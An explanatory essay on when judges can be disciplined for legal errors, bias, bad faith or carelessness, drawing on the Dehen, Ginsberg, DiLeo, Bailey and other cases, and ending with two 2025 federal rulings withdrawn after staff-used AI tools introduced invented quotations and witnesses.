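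The judge must find that the proposed guardian is "capable and reputable", that the guardianship is in the young person's best interests, and that both the guardian and the young person agree to it. The judge must also find that reunification with one or both parents is not viable because of abuse, neglect, abandonment or something similar, and that returning to the home country is not in the young person's best interests. If all of this is established, the court must grant the petition. The disciplinary case concerned five petitions before Dehen.

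| Petitioner, country | Dehen's ruling | Main reasons | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpeno, El Salvador | Denied, April 2023 | No proof that reunification was not viable | Court of appeals reversed in January 2024; Dehen then granted it |
| Ayala, Honduras | Denied, August 2023 | Guardianship would last only months; strong ties to Honduras | Court of appeals reversed in February 2024; Dehen then granted it |
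| X.V.L., Nicaragua | Denied, December 2023 | She wanted an immigration benefit; her proposed guardian was in the country illegally and spoke no English | No appeal |
| J.C.L., Ecuador | Denied, February 2024 | An immigration benefit is not a listed purpose; too little evidence against a return to Ecuador | No appeal |
| A.M.A., Ethiopia | None | None | Chief judge of the district removed him in March 2024 |

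The panel found that Dehen had broken the rule requiring judges to act "without bias or prejudice". He had asked Ayala and X.V.L. whether they were in the country "legally or illegally". Three other judges who handled these petitions gave evidence. Judge Stanfield had told him that immigration status was not for them to decide, and Judge McCarthy had the impression that he disagreed with "the law and the policy behind it". One lawyer had brought about 20 such petitions and another about 10, and each had lost only the one that Dehen denied. Dehen testified that he had merely made a legal error and was not opposed to granting petitions, but the panel did not believe him.

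It argued that the statute's requirements were clear and that a possible immigration benefit was no reason to deny a petition, yet Dehen asked irrelevant questions and denied petitions even after his colleagues had corrected him. It concluded that an honest misreading could not explain this, so he must have been biased against the petitioners or the law itself.

The supreme court rejected the premise. The legislature had left "capable and reputable" and "not viable" undefined, and had defined "best interests" only by reference to another statute, as "all relevant factors to be considered and evaluated". The chapter's list of purposes was also in tension with its definition of the people it helps. The list covers things such as support, housing, schooling and protection from trafficking, but not immigration, while the definition depends on federal immigration law. The justices thought the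 legislature may well have meant to help young people obtain immigration status, but Dehen had correctly written that this benefit was not among the listed purposes.

In the J.C.L. case, the panel and the court read the same order very differently. When the court of appeals reversed the Corpeno denial, it wrote in a footnote that judges must apply the statutory criteria and not consider "collateral consequences" of the decision. Both Dehen and the board took that phrase to include immigration benefits. Two weeks later, Dehen denied J.C.L.'s petition, partly because her lawyer had mentioned an immigration benefit and he believed he could not consider it. The panel and the board faulted him for ignoring the footnote. The justices called this ironic because he had expressly relied on it.

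Without a clear statute, most of the panel's other evidence carried little weight. Colleagues had told Dehen he was wrong, but a judge may disagree with colleagues when there is no controlling precedent. Lawyers found him unusually probing, but judges differ in style. The chief judge had removed him from A.M.A.'s case because a reasonable observer might question his impartiality, but the rule the board invoked allows discipline only for actual bias. The court presumes that judges set their biases aside, and it held that adverse rulings alone almost never prove otherwise.

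The court treated bias and the clarity of the statute as separate questions, so actual bias would have been misconduct even if the law was unsettled. But the unclear law weakened the finding of bias, because the panel had inferred Dehen's motive largely from how wrong his rulings were, and an arguable ruling is poor evidence of a bad motive.

The opinion is less convincing about evidence that did not depend on the statute's wording. McCarthy had described a judge who disliked the policy, not one who read the text differently, but the court treated the colleagues' evidence as a disagreement over interpretation. The court normally defers to a panel's factual findings unless they are clearly wrong, yet it did not separately explain why the panel's disbelief of Dehen should carry so little weight. One answer is that disbelieving a judge's account of his motives does not prove what they were,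 and the board had to prove bias by clear and convincing evidence. The justices themselves called some of Dehen's questions irrelevant and "potentially offensive", and noted that he had never given persuasive authority for asking about legal status.

The board's choice of charge may also have affected the result. It accused Dehen of being biased. It did not charge him with displaying bias through words or conduct, a separate violation that does not require proof of what a judge thinks, or with failing to step aside from the guardianship cases. The court left both charges open for future cases.

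### Nine months instead of six

The third matter required no judgment about legal error, because the complaint was about how Dehen held court rather than any ruling he made. On November 4, 2022, he presided over a remote juvenile session, which included confidential cases, from the passenger seat of a moving car while his wife drove them to a relative's swim meet. He admitted to the panel that this had been a bad idea, and later argued to the supreme court that the alternatives were to cancel at less than a day's notice or find a replacement. The court found misconduct, though of a less serious kind than in the matter of the writs.

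The panel had recommended a censure and a six-month suspension without pay for all three matters. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld only two and imposed a censure and a nine-month suspension. The allegation of bias against young non-citizens did not affect the sanction, as the ABA Journal reported in *Presiding over remote court calendar while riding in car*.

The justices attributed the longer suspension to the writs. Dehen had used the power of his office in a workplace dispute, and after losing he had reissued the order in a different form. The attorney general and the court of appeals had to deal with the matter twice, and L.S., whom he was trying to help, went about two months without work or pay. Dehen showed little remorse and had a disciplinary record, including a private admonition in 2022 for abusing the prestige of his office.

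No earlier Minnesota case was closely similar. The court had suspended one judge for six months for negotiating a discount from his own lawyer while appointing that lawyer to work on cases before him, and another for a year for sexual advances to a court reporter and other misconduct. It had removed only four judges, and it declined to remove Dehen. He had already given notice that he would retire on October 10, less than three weeks after the decision, so the court ordered that once he retired, the rest of the suspension would apply to his right to practise law.

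### What makes law clear

The simplest source of clarity is text that leaves the judge nothing to weigh, such as Montana's minimum sentence or a maximum fine. A statute can also be clear on only some points. Chapter 257D leaves the court room to judge best interests, but the court "must" grant a petition that meets the requirements. Dehen found at least one requirement unmet in each of his four denials. If he had found every requirement met and still refused because he disliked the immigration consequences, the newness of the statute would not have helped him.

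Precedent can settle what the text leaves open, as *Lyon County* did for judges who claim inherent powers. Non-binding guidance may also help make the law clear. According to the National Center for State Courts, New York's highest court removed Judge Doyle in 2014 for presiding over nine matters that involved her close friend, her campaign manager or her personal lawyers. She argued that she had made an honest mistake because the matters were uncontested. The court pointed to a similar removal in 1982 and to advisory ethics opinions dating back to at least 1994.

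Judges can only follow the law as it stands when they rule. The Minnesota court therefore looked at chapter 257D from the position of a trial judge in 2023 and early 2024. Dehen heard the Corpeno petition nine months after the legislature passed the statute, and the first appellate decision to interpret it in any depth came a year after that hearing. By then he had denied three of the petitions and held hearings on the other two, and only his ruling on J.C.L. came later.

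DiLeo objected that New Jersey was judging him by a disciplinary standard it had not yet announced when he held the trial, but the court reprimanded him anyway. That seems right, because the brothers' right to a lawyer was long settled, and that was the law he had to know as a trial judge.

A direct order from a higher court is the hardest thing for a judge to misread innocently, because it applies to the very dispute before him. Dehen interpreted the October decision as forbidding only pay at the top of the scale. The court of appeals replied that it had "squarely addressed" whether he had authority to set the salary at all. Chief Judge Sutton's point in the Boasberg matter, that circumstances may differ after a reversal, does not help Dehen, because his second writ concerned the same employee, administrator and claimed power. Only the amount and the form of the writ had changed. But an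 order can be worded unclearly. The Corpeno footnote, from the same court of appeals, was vague enough for Dehen to use it as a reason for denying another petition.

Warnings from people without authority over the judge are harder to assess. In New York, a judge named Burke kept imposing parking fines above $150 after the court clerk told him that was the maximum. The state's commission accepted that he did not have to take her word for it, but found that her comment should have prompted him to check. In Mississippi, a judge named Boland repeatedly jailed a man and argued that the statute she had relied on was confusing. A court rejected this argument because she had jailed the man again after his lawyer pointed out the mistake.

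Dehen's colleagues warned him too, and they knew more law than a court clerk. But while Burke could have looked up the maximum fine, Dehen could have read all of chapter 257D and still not known which factors bear on a young person's best interests. A warning gives a judge a reason to check the law, but it doesn't make unsettled law clear.

### Whether a new statute gives judges a licence to resist

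A new statute usually has no appellate decisions behind it. If unsettled law protects judges from discipline, a judge who dislikes the statute can keep interpreting it narrowly until a higher court intervenes. The Corpeno appeal took nine months, and Dehen denied two more petitions in that time. Some people also cannot usefully appeal. X.V.L.'s lawyer testified that she lacked the money. J.C.L. was about a week from her 21st birthday at her hearing, and the guardianship expires at 21. Dehen ruled three months later, when an appeal could no longer have given her a guardian.

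The protection is narrower than this objection suggests, because it covers only questions that the text leaves open, and each appellate decision narrows it further. Dehen granted both petitions that the court of appeals sent back to him, which is some evidence that he would follow an instruction he disagreed with. A judge who kept denying similar petitions for reasons the higher court had rejected would be acting contrary to clear law.

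Litigants also have a remedy that does not depend on proving misconduct. A.M.A.'s lawyer asked for a different judge, citing transcripts and orders from the earlier cases. Dehen refused, but the chief judge granted the request less than two months later, before any ruling on her petition. Removing a judge from one case requires only a reasonable doubt about his impartiality, and it harms him far less than a suspension, so a lower standard is easier to justify.

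Disciplining judges for resisting new statutes would also punish judges who were not resisting. Some judge has to be the first to interpret each statute, and a judge who risked suspension for departing from the local consensus would have a strong reason to follow it even when it was wrong. The justices made this point about Dehen's colleagues and added that judges answer for their decisions on appeal and ultimately to voters. Accountability to voters is a weak safeguard here, because the petitioners were not citizens and could not vote. Appeal is a better safeguard, but it depends on someone bringing one.

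X.V.L. is the hardest case for the court's position. She had no appeal, and her lawyer thought the judge's questions were unusual but accepted that judges need to ask questions to understand a case. Disciplining the judge would not have given her a guardian. She needed an affordable appeal or a different judge while her petition was still pending.

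## Proving bad faith

Even when the law is clear, a wrong ruling does not show why the judge made it. A commission that alleges bad faith has to prove more about the judge's state of mind than that he meant to rule as he did. The Texas judicial conduct commission proposed intent to make the ruling as the test in a case that led to *In re Inquiry Concerning Honorable Carl Ginsberg* (2018), in which a Special Court of Review of three appellate justices heard the charges afresh. The justices rejected that test because judges intend all their rulings, apart from clerical slips and the like, so every legal error would become misconduct. The commission had taken the test from cases about other behaviour, such as a judge's Facebook posts about a trial in her own courtroom. For rulings, the definitions of bad faith depend on the judge's purpose and on what he knew about the limits of his power.

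### The California and Texas definitions

California's definition comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Broadman v. Commission on Judicial Performance* (1998). A judge acts in bad faith in any of three ways:

- performing a judicial act for a corrupt purpose, which means any purpose other than "the faithful discharge of judicial duties";
- performing a judicial act while knowing that it is beyond a judge's lawful power;
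- exceeding that power with "a conscious disregard" for its limits.

The last of these covers recklessness, where a judge knows that he is unsure how far his power extends and goes ahead without taking reasonable steps to find out. California's Commission on Judicial Performance later applied it to Howard Broadman, the judge in the 1998 case, who had ended a hearing without letting the parties present evidence or question witnesses. He had asked at the end whether they had anything to add, but the Commission did not accept this as a substitute. The judges who heard the evidence thought the plaintiff would probably have lost anyway, but this did not excuse Broadman.

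Earlier California decisions had described bad faith as doing something the judge "knew or should have known" was unlawful. Broadman and the California Judges Association argued that this wording exposed judges to discipline for honest mistakes, especially after unpopular decisions. The court agreed that the phrase was misleading, because lawyers associate it with negligence, and held that negligence alone is not bad faith. But the 1998 definition is broader than the one in *Furey* (1987), where the Supreme Court of California had required an improper purpose as well as knowledge. Under *Broadman*, knowledge is enough.

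Texas kept the words "should have known" in its definition of bad faith. In *In Re Barr* (1998), Barajas defined it as a specific intent to use the office for a purpose that the judge "knew or should have known" was beyond his legitimate authority. The judge must intend the purpose but need not realise that it is illegitimate.

Suppose a state used to let judges jail people for three days for ignoring a parking ticket, but a clear new statute replaced jail with a fine. Two years later, a judge who never read the notice of the change and does not know about it jails a man for three days. She has nothing against him. In California this is not bad faith, because she was trying to do her job and neither knew nor suspected that she was exceeding her power. She did intend to punish a parking offence with jail, though, and should have known that she no longer could, which fits the Texas definition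 of bad faith. If she had seen the notice but not read it because she preferred not to know, California would probably call that conscious disregard.

Two qualifications narrow the gap. Texas decisions also require misconduct to be willful, and the Special Court of Review's *In re Mullin* treats willfulness as more than an error of judgment or a lack of diligence. A Texas tribunal could use that definition to excuse the judge, although it is hard to reconcile with "should have known". California could discipline her for prejudicial conduct, a lesser category that includes good-faith acts an objective observer would think damaging to public esteem for the courts.

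The standard of proof widens the gap further. California requires clear and convincing evidence, while a Texas commission only has to show that its account is more likely true than not.

### Evidence of a judge's state of mind

The most direct evidence of bad faith is what the judge said. James Barr, a judge in Harris County, Texas, jailed a sheriff's deputy, Paul Rendon, in January 1996 for missing an earlier hearing. Defence lawyers had subpoenaed the deputy, but the subpoena lacked the required signature, and neither side had asked for his arrest. The ordinary penalty for ignoring a subpoena was a fine of up to $500. Barr set bail at $50,000, acknowledged this was unreasonable, and refused to consider lowering it until the next day. He said he wanted the deputy to "smell the smells" of jail and wanted to rub the sheriff's department's nose in it. He also admitted he had not researched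 the law on jailing witnesses.

Barajas concluded that Barr had jailed Rendon as an example to the local police forces, which Barr thought should be more responsive to defendants' needs at trial. The tribunal upheld a recommendation to remove Barr from office for this and other conduct, including sexual remarks to female prosecutors. California's definition would have covered the jailing too, since Barr had an improper purpose and knew that he had not checked what his powers were.

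A personal stake gives a judge a motive, as when Judge Dehen in Minnesota ordered a raise for his own court reporter. But a suspicious pattern can have an innocent explanation. The Texas commission pointed out that over three years, Judge Ginsberg had given 35 percent of his mediator appointments to one firm or its affiliates and another 18 percent to one individual. Ginsberg testified that he chose mediators whose work he knew from private practice and that he had never worked or socialised with any of them. The commission had no evidence that the mediators lacked merit, and all three justices rejected the charge.

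An earlier warning helps to prove that a judge knew the rule. In May 1991 California's commission told Broadman in writing that he had broken the rule against public comment on pending cases by defending one of his sentencing decisions to reporters. He could not claim to have misunderstood the rule when he defended the same decision to *Time* magazine that November. Because he was not acting as a judge when he gave the interview, the court classed it as prejudicial conduct, but it cited the earlier warning when it chose his sanction.

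A reversal is an even clearer warning. The Special Court of Review gave the example of the judge in *Mullin*, who tried to influence the ruling on a motion to remove her from a case. After a higher court called this "blatantly improper", she did the same with another such motion.

Concealment and implausible explanations are also evidence of bad faith, and they decided the most serious charge against Broadman. In January 1995 he was due to sentence Levert Hooks, an HIV-positive man convicted of raping a 15-year-old girl. Hooks had a right to be sentenced within 20 court days of the verdict, and Broadman asked him to waive it so that the lawyers could research some questions. The defence lawyer asked why this would take two months. "Trust me," Broadman replied, and Hooks agreed. Broadman then revealed that he was thinking of ordering the prison system not to treat Hooks's HIV. The lawyer immediately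 tried to withdraw the waiver, but Broadman refused.

Four days later Broadman told the lawyer that he had misspoken and had meant only that the research would take all that time. He sentenced Hooks to 50 years and made no order about treatment. The commission thought his prompt correction reduced the matter to prejudicial conduct, but the Supreme Court of California found bad faith. Even if "trust me" referred to the research, Broadman had hidden the reason for the delay until he had the waiver, and the lawyer's immediate protest showed that the judge had tricked him. The court did not specify the form of bad faith. A corrupt purpose fits best, since judges may ask for waivers but not obtain them by deception. The court publicly censured Broadman for this, for his press interviews, and for trying to help the other side in a malpractice case against a lawyer he disliked.

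### Why adverse rulings almost never prove bias

Losing parties often cite a judge's rulings as proof of bias. In *Liteky v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held that rulings alone "almost never" justify removing a judge from a case for bias. A ruling by itself can't show that the judge relied on anything outside the case, such as a grudge or a friendship. Without such an outside source, a ruling is very rarely hostile or favourable enough to be evidence of bias.

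The Court did not strictly require an outside source. A judge can be biased without one, and having one does not make a judge unfair. The rule also does not cover remarks that accompany a ruling. Barr's order to jail the deputy might have looked like an overreaction to a missing witness if he had not explained what he was trying to achieve.

*Liteky* was about recusal, which requires only a reasonable appearance of bias, not proof of actual bias. A judge's rulings are usually not enough to meet even this easier test. The Third Circuit followed that general rule when a litigant named Frazier sought a judge's removal because she had allegedly misapplied the law in his current and earlier lawsuits.

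Rulings are even weaker evidence when a commission has to prove actual bias, as Minnesota's board had to in the Dehen case. But a ruling that the law cannot explain gives a commission reason to look for another explanation, and it can strengthen other evidence of bias, such as a remark or a personal connection.

California's category of prejudicial conduct allows judges to be disciplined for how some of their conduct looks. The Supreme Court of California objected to Broadman's interviews partly because a judge who publicly defends a ruling while it is on appeal looks like an advocate for one side. It reached that conclusion without deciding whether Broadman was biased.

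### Two judges who resisted a statute

Carl Ginsberg, a trial judge in Dallas, objected to a new Texas statute that generally required judges to appoint mediators in rotation from a list. On August 31, 2015, the day before it took effect, he issued a standing order, which applies to every case in a judge's court. The order declared the statute unconstitutional, arguing that choosing a mediator is a judicial function that the legislature may not take over. Ginsberg wrote that his oath left him "no choice" but to disobey. Seventeen months later someone complained anonymously. The commission publicly admonished him, and he vacated the order.

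The Special Court of Review reversed the admonition two to one, although it found two legal errors. Ginsberg had decided a constitutional question that no party had raised, and he had not given the attorney general the advance notice that Texas law requires. The majority did not consider either error egregious. In 1923, the Texas Supreme Court had itself struck down a statute outside any case, and the state's highest criminal court had once overlooked the same notice requirement. On bad faith, the majority believed Ginsberg's testimony that he wanted only to resolve the constitutional question, and no evidence contradicted him.

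The majority also dismissed the charge that he had disobeyed the mediator statute, because the statute was unclear. The statute did not mention merit, but the conduct code required judges to appoint on merit. Some judges published lists of mediators with a warning that nobody had checked their qualifications, and others set demanding entry requirements.

Justice Cindy Olson Bourland dissented on the standing order. She did not think Ginsberg had a malicious or corrupt motive, but she found bad faith under the *Barr* definition because he should have known that he could not rule on a statute outside a live dispute. His own expert witness agreed that introductory constitutional law courses teach this, and Ginsberg agreed that every judge knows or should know not to give advisory opinions. He had been a judge for nine years and had considered other ways of challenging the statute. He did not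 know of the 1923 decision when he issued his order.

Because Ginsberg had never heard of the old case, it could make his error look less extreme, which is how the majority used it, but it could not show that he was sincere. The evidence of his sincerity was his testimony and the written order. Both opinions quoted the same definition, but the majority concentrated on whether Ginsberg was honest, and Bourland on what a judge with his training ought to have known. In California, showing that he should have known would not have been enough, and Bourland would have needed her further evidence that he actually knew he was exceeding his power.

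In October 2021, Robert Adrian, a judge in Adams County, Illinois, found Drew Clinton, then 18, guilty of sexually assaulting a 16-year-old girl at a graduation party. The conviction carried a mandatory term of incarceration. On January 3, 2022, Adrian vacated his own finding and declared Clinton not guilty, without challenging the statute that required the sentence. According to the Illinois Courts Commission's (2024) summary of the complaint, he did this to get around the law and spare Clinton the sentence. The complaint also alleged that nine days later Adrian told a prosecutor to leave the courtroom, saying he could not be fair to him, because the prosecutor had "liked" a social media comment criticising Adrian.

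After a three-day hearing, the commission removed Adrian from office on February 23, 2024. It found that he had got around the law and abused his office "to indulge his own sense of justice", according to the decision quoted in The Independent. The commission could have imposed a milder penalty, from a reprimand to an unpaid suspension, but it saw "ample grounds" for removing him at once.

A judge who honestly comes to doubt the evidence after a guilty verdict may have good reason to change the verdict, so Adrian's change did not by itself prove bad faith. The commission's finding was about why he made it. His acquittal was also hard to correct, because American prosecutors generally cannot appeal one. Ginsberg's order, by contrast, was probably open to review. A mediator who lost work because of it could have asked a higher court to make him follow the statute, though none did.

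### Whether the test rewards silence

These cases suggest an objection to any test based on a judge's state of mind. Barr supplied much of the evidence against himself, and a more discreet judge could have jailed the same deputy with a one-line order about a missed hearing. The deputy would have spent the same night in jail, but the commission would have had a much harder case. Judges might learn from this to explain less, which is what the Michigan Supreme Court feared in the Hocking case.

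Commissions can infer intent from circumstances. Broadman argued that the court had to accept an innocent explanation if the evidence was consistent with one. The Supreme Court of California rejected this argument because it would have amounted to requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt. Even without Barr's remarks, a commission would have had the defective subpoena, the lack of any request for an arrest, and bail a hundred times the maximum fine. Together, these facts are difficult to explain as an attempt to secure a witness.

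Leaving a decision unexplained hurts honest judges too. Ginsberg's order set out his legal reasoning before anyone had complained about him, so the justices could compare it with his later testimony. A judge who disobeyed the statute without explanation could have offered only his testimony, given after the commission had accused him.

The reply is weaker for a single ruling that depends on the judge's own assessment of the evidence. Adrian's guilty verdict was on record when he reversed it, so a commission could ask what had changed in less than three months. If he had acquitted Clinton in October 2021 for the same reason without disclosing it, the acquittal would have looked like ordinary reasonable doubt, and a commission would have had almost no evidence to the contrary.

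## A single grave or careless error

A judge can face discipline for one serious error even without proof of a bad motive. Tamra Gormley, a family-court judge in Kentucky, argued that the state's disciplinary rules protected honest mistakes and that a commission had to show a pattern before it could punish her. The Kentucky Supreme Court disagreed and held that a single egregious error can be enough, according to Midpage's summary of *Gormley v. Judicial Conduct Commission* (2011).

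The error was a contempt ruling at a hearing in February 2008. Judges can punish people on the spot for contempt committed in front of them. If the alleged contempt happened elsewhere, the accused has a right to notice of the charge and a chance to answer it. Gormley used the on-the-spot procedure for contempt outside her courtroom and relied on information from only one side.

The commission also disciplined her for denying proper notice in a custody case, and for a standing order that barred changes to Toyota employees' child support for the rest of 2009. The court found bad faith in both matters. It upheld public reprimands and a 45-day suspension without pay, but the bad faith makes the case a poor guide to the penalty for an egregious error alone.

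Other courts have refused to go this far. In 1984 Alabama declined to discipline a judge named Sheffield for misusing the contempt power, because Sheffield had not acted in bad faith. The New Jersey Supreme Court mentioned that decision when it chose its own test in the case of Louis DiLeo, the municipal judge it reprimanded in 2014.

### The trial of the Kirkland brothers

Police in Linden, New Jersey, arrested Anthony and Wendell Kirkland in October 2009. The charges concerned five lug nuts, the tyre they held in place, burglary tools and a small amount of marijuana. Prosecutors reduced the charges to minor offences. In April 2010 the brothers told DiLeo they wanted to hire their own lawyer. He gave them three weeks and said they had waived a public defender by choosing this. They came back without a lawyer, and Wendell asked for a public defender. DiLeo refused and set a trial date.

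The trial began at 9:13 p.m. on May 12 and lasted 52 minutes. The prosecutor was absent, and nothing in the record suggests that DiLeo looked for him. DiLeo questioned the arresting officer himself, let the officer cross-examine the brothers, and then questioned Anthony at length. He rejected the brothers' account largely because of answers he had drawn out of them. He convicted both men on every charge, and they spent 124 days in jail.

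On appeal, even the state agreed that DiLeo had violated the brothers' rights. The appeals judge acquitted them of the marijuana charge and sent the other charges to another court, where both pleaded guilty to breach of the peace.

DiLeo blamed an overloaded court calendar. He also thought the request for a public defender was a delaying tactic, and said the prosecutor often left early. The New Jersey Supreme Court replied that a backlog never outweighs a defendant's constitutional rights. It found the errors egregious because they involved fundamental rights and basic procedures that any competent judge would recognise. The disciplinary committee had counted the brothers' time in jail against DiLeo but had given him credit for the steps he took to prevent a repetition.

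The committee did not find misconduct in DiLeo's procedural errors at sentencing, although the appeals judge had listed several, including jail terms longer than the law allowed as a condition of probation. The opinion does not explain why. One possible reason is that an appeal can correct a sentencing mistake fairly well, but a higher court has little reliable evidence to review after a trial with no defence lawyer and a judge acting as prosecutor.

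### Judge Bailey's search order

A Special Court of Review made up of three Texas appellate justices reached the opposite result in *In re Inquiry Concerning the Honorable Jonathan Bailey* (2022), although the judge's error there also violated settled law. Michael Simone was awaiting trial for violence against his wife, and his bail terms barred him from having a gun. Judge Bailey was handling both the criminal case and the couple's divorce. At the divorce hearing in August 2019, the wife testified that the children had seen an unsecured handgun the previous weekend. Simone denied having one, but admitted that he had once fired seven rounds into a teddy bear. Bailey ordered officers to search Simone's car and home, and told Simone to stay in the courtroom until they were ready to take him there. The officers found no guns.

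A Texas search warrant requires a sworn written statement, and the judge who issues it must be neutral. Nobody had asked Bailey for a warrant, and he had no sworn statement. In 1928 the state's highest criminal court had rejected a search for liquor that a magistrate had authorised based on witnesses' testimony in court. The justices considered that decision directly applicable and rejected Bailey's argument that the law on people awaiting trial was unsettled.

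The justices still vacated Bailey's public warning because the error was not shocking or flagrant. Bailey had heard disturbing evidence, believed he was protecting someone, and thought a limited search would harm Simone less than putting him back in jail. The justices found no bad faith and no pattern, since Bailey's two earlier disciplinary cases had not involved improper warrants. They dismissed an incompetence charge over the same order for the same reasons, so a Texas commission can't avoid the egregiousness requirement by calling a legal error incompetence.

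The reasoning is not entirely consistent. The justices held that the law was settled, but then cited the lack of a bright-line rule on the privacy of people on bail as a reason the error was not flagrant. They also relied on Bailey's sincerity to find the error less than egregious, although bad faith is a separate ground for discipline. In Minnesota, the court found Judge Dehen's writs egregious despite his sincerity about his court reporter's pay.

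The result is easier to defend than the reasoning. Simone had to wait in a courtroom and submit to a search of his home, while the Kirklands lost four months of their lives. Bailey was responding to a possible immediate danger, and DiLeo to a crowded calendar. New Jersey's court had made a similar allowance in 1985, when it declined to discipline a judge named Thomson for a serious error in dealing with an agitated, uncontrollable defendant.

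### What this judge knew and what any judge should know

New Jersey's test is objective because it relies on the standard of a reasonably competent judge. A subjective test, such as the one Alabama applied to Sheffield, depends on what the particular judge knew or intended. The two differ most when a judge doesn't know the law. Suppose DiLeo honestly believed that defendants who try to hire a lawyer lose their right to a public defender. That belief would be a complete defence under a purely subjective test, but no defence under an objective one. A purely subjective test would therefore give more protection to judges who know less law.

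DiLeo argued that an objective test would expose judges to misconduct claims whenever a higher court reversed them. But the New Jersey court also required clear law and an aggravating factor, so a reversal alone would not establish misconduct. Maine's highest court, which devised the objective test, had argued that the public should know what standard of conduct judges must meet, and that judges should know how closely a commission will examine them. An objective test also fits the purpose of discipline better, since litigants need protection from a judge who doesn't know the basic rules as much as from one who ignores them.

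DiLeo preferred California's test, which he described as requiring bad faith, bias, abuse of authority and intentional disregard of the law. But the California formula that the New Jersey court quoted lists these as alternatives and adds another, "disregard for fundamental rights", so he might well have lost under that test too.

Violating a basic right is not enough by itself to make an error egregious. Gormley, DiLeo and Bailey all violated one, but Bailey escaped discipline. The result seems to depend on how much harm the error caused, how urgent the situation was and how obvious the rule was.

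A judge's experience has a smaller role. Long service is evidence that the judge knew the rule, which is relevant under a subjective test. It should matter less under an objective test, because a new judge has to meet the same standard. The New Jersey court mentioned that DiLeo had been a judge for about seven years, but it based its decision on what any competent judge would know.

### Careless process

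Commissions also discipline judges for failing to do the work that a reliable ruling requires. The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial Conduct Reporter* (2020) collects examples from eviction cases, where a few minutes of inattention can lead to a tenant losing their home. In 2015 Arizona's commission reprimanded Judge Carrillo for signing a judgment against a tenant, Brittany Gordon, without a trial, although Gordon had offered a defence. The judgment also included overdue rent that nobody had discussed at the hearing. Carrillo said she had not noticed that the judgment differed from the landlord's original claim. The commission replied that, despite her years on the bench, she did not know what a fair eviction case requires.

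In 2020 New York's commission censured a judge named Knopf for ordering an eviction after a hearing at which the landlord had not produced the legally required documents. A proper review would have revealed the gaps. Knopf later granted the tenant's request to cancel the order but called him a "deadbeat", which the commission treated as a further fault because it suggested bias.

Even if the tenants had owed the rent, that would not have excused the judges in these cases. Courts have to establish such facts by following a procedure, and a judge who skips it has only guessed, even if the guess is right. A judge can follow every step and still misread a difficult statute, which is an ordinary legal error. Carelessness is often easier to prove than a bad motive, because a missing document or an unread file shows up in the court record.

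### Two federal rulings with invented material

In summer 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained false quotations. One ruling also referred to witnesses who did not appear in the court record. Staff in both judges' chambers had used generative AI.

| | Julien Neals, New Jersey | Henry Wingate, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Investors' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix | Challenge to a state law against diversity programmes in public schools |
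| Use of AI | A law-school intern used ChatGPT for legal research | A law clerk used Perplexity to help draft the order from public court filings |
| Ruling issued | June 30 | July 20 |
| False material | Two statements attributed to the defendants, quotations missing from the cited cases, and wrong outcomes for some of those cases | Parties who were not in the case, misquoted state law, unsupported facts, and declarations from four people who appear nowhere in the case |
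| Lawyers' objection | July 22 | July 22 |
| Judge's response | Withdrew the ruling on July 23 and issued a new one on August 19 | Replaced the order on July 23 |

Neals told the parties only that his ruling had been "entered in error". The defence lawyers' letter had not mentioned AI, but an anonymous source soon told Reuters that a temporary assistant had used it.

Wingate was less forthcoming. Mississippi's lawyers asked him to keep the original order in the public record and to clarify what had happened. He refused on August 1, calling the mistakes "clerical" and writing, "No further explanation is warranted". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, he had also backdated the corrected order.

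Senator Charles Grassley, the committee's chairman, wrote to both judges on October 6 to ask whether anyone in their chambers had used AI, who had checked the rulings, and why the originals had disappeared from the public record. In the letter to Wingate, Grassley (2025) pointed to another case assigned to the same judge, in which a magistrate judge had recently ordered a lawyer to explain under oath how citations to non-existent authorities had got into a brief.

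Both judges replied through the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the agency that supports the federal judiciary. Neals (2025) wrote that the intern had broken the rules of his chambers and the law school. He also wrote that an early draft had gone onto the docket, the court's official record of a case, without the usual review. His ban on using AI for research and drafting had only been verbal, so he put it in writing.

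Wingate (2025) also described the order as an unreviewed early draft. He had used "clerical" to mean a failure to confirm information rather than an error in legal reasoning. He now requires a second law clerk to review every draft and has staff attach printed copies of all cited cases.

Grassley's inquiry also contained a mistake. In the letter to Neals, Grassley (2025) complained that the new opinion did not mention the withdrawn one, but Neals pointed to a footnote acknowledging that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and withdrawn it. The footnote did not mention the invented quotations or the use of AI.

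In a Senate speech later that month, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee as *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley said he appreciated that the judges had finally accepted responsibility. But he rejected blaming staff as an excuse, because a lawyer cannot blame a paralegal for a bad brief. He also threatened that Congress would act if the judiciary did not.

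The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that a judiciary task force had already issued interim guidance on July 31, eight days after both judges removed their rulings. The guidance recommends that users independently verify everything an AI tool produces and consider whether to disclose its use. It also reminds judges that they are accountable for work done with AI. Permanent policies were still to come.

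### Error of law, carelessness or lack of candour

Most of what was wrong with these rulings was not legal error. The check for merits-related complaints shows this most clearly in Neals's case. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that his new opinion reached the same result as the old one. The complaint that he had attributed invented statements to the defendants remained.

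A lack of diligence describes the fault better. In ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, Bruce Green, a legal ethics professor at Fordham, pointed to judges' duties of competence and diligence and said judges can face sanctions for the same kinds of error as lawyers. Knopf is the closest comparison, because a proper review would have exposed the problem in all three cases. Wingate could have noticed that the parties were wrong by reading the first page of the complaint.

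The judges' letters leave out facts needed to assess how serious the carelessness was. Neither judge said who put the draft on the docket or whether he had read it. If a staff member posted a draft the judge had never seen, his fault was poor supervision, but if he read and approved it, he overlooked falsehoods in his own ruling, which is worse. The letters also share several sentences almost word for word, including one that the draft "should have never been docketed". This suggests that someone coordinated the replies, and it makes them less useful as personal accounts.

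Neals and Wingate both described a review process with several stages, which counts in their favour. In 2011 a Pennsylvania disciplinary court removed Judge Merlo partly because her staff had standing instructions to enter eviction judgments while she was away. Her carelessness was a regular practice, whereas Neals and Wingate each described a single failure of a process meant to prevent carelessness. But Neals overstated his case when he called the episode "unforeseeable", because he had already banned the use of AI for this kind of work.

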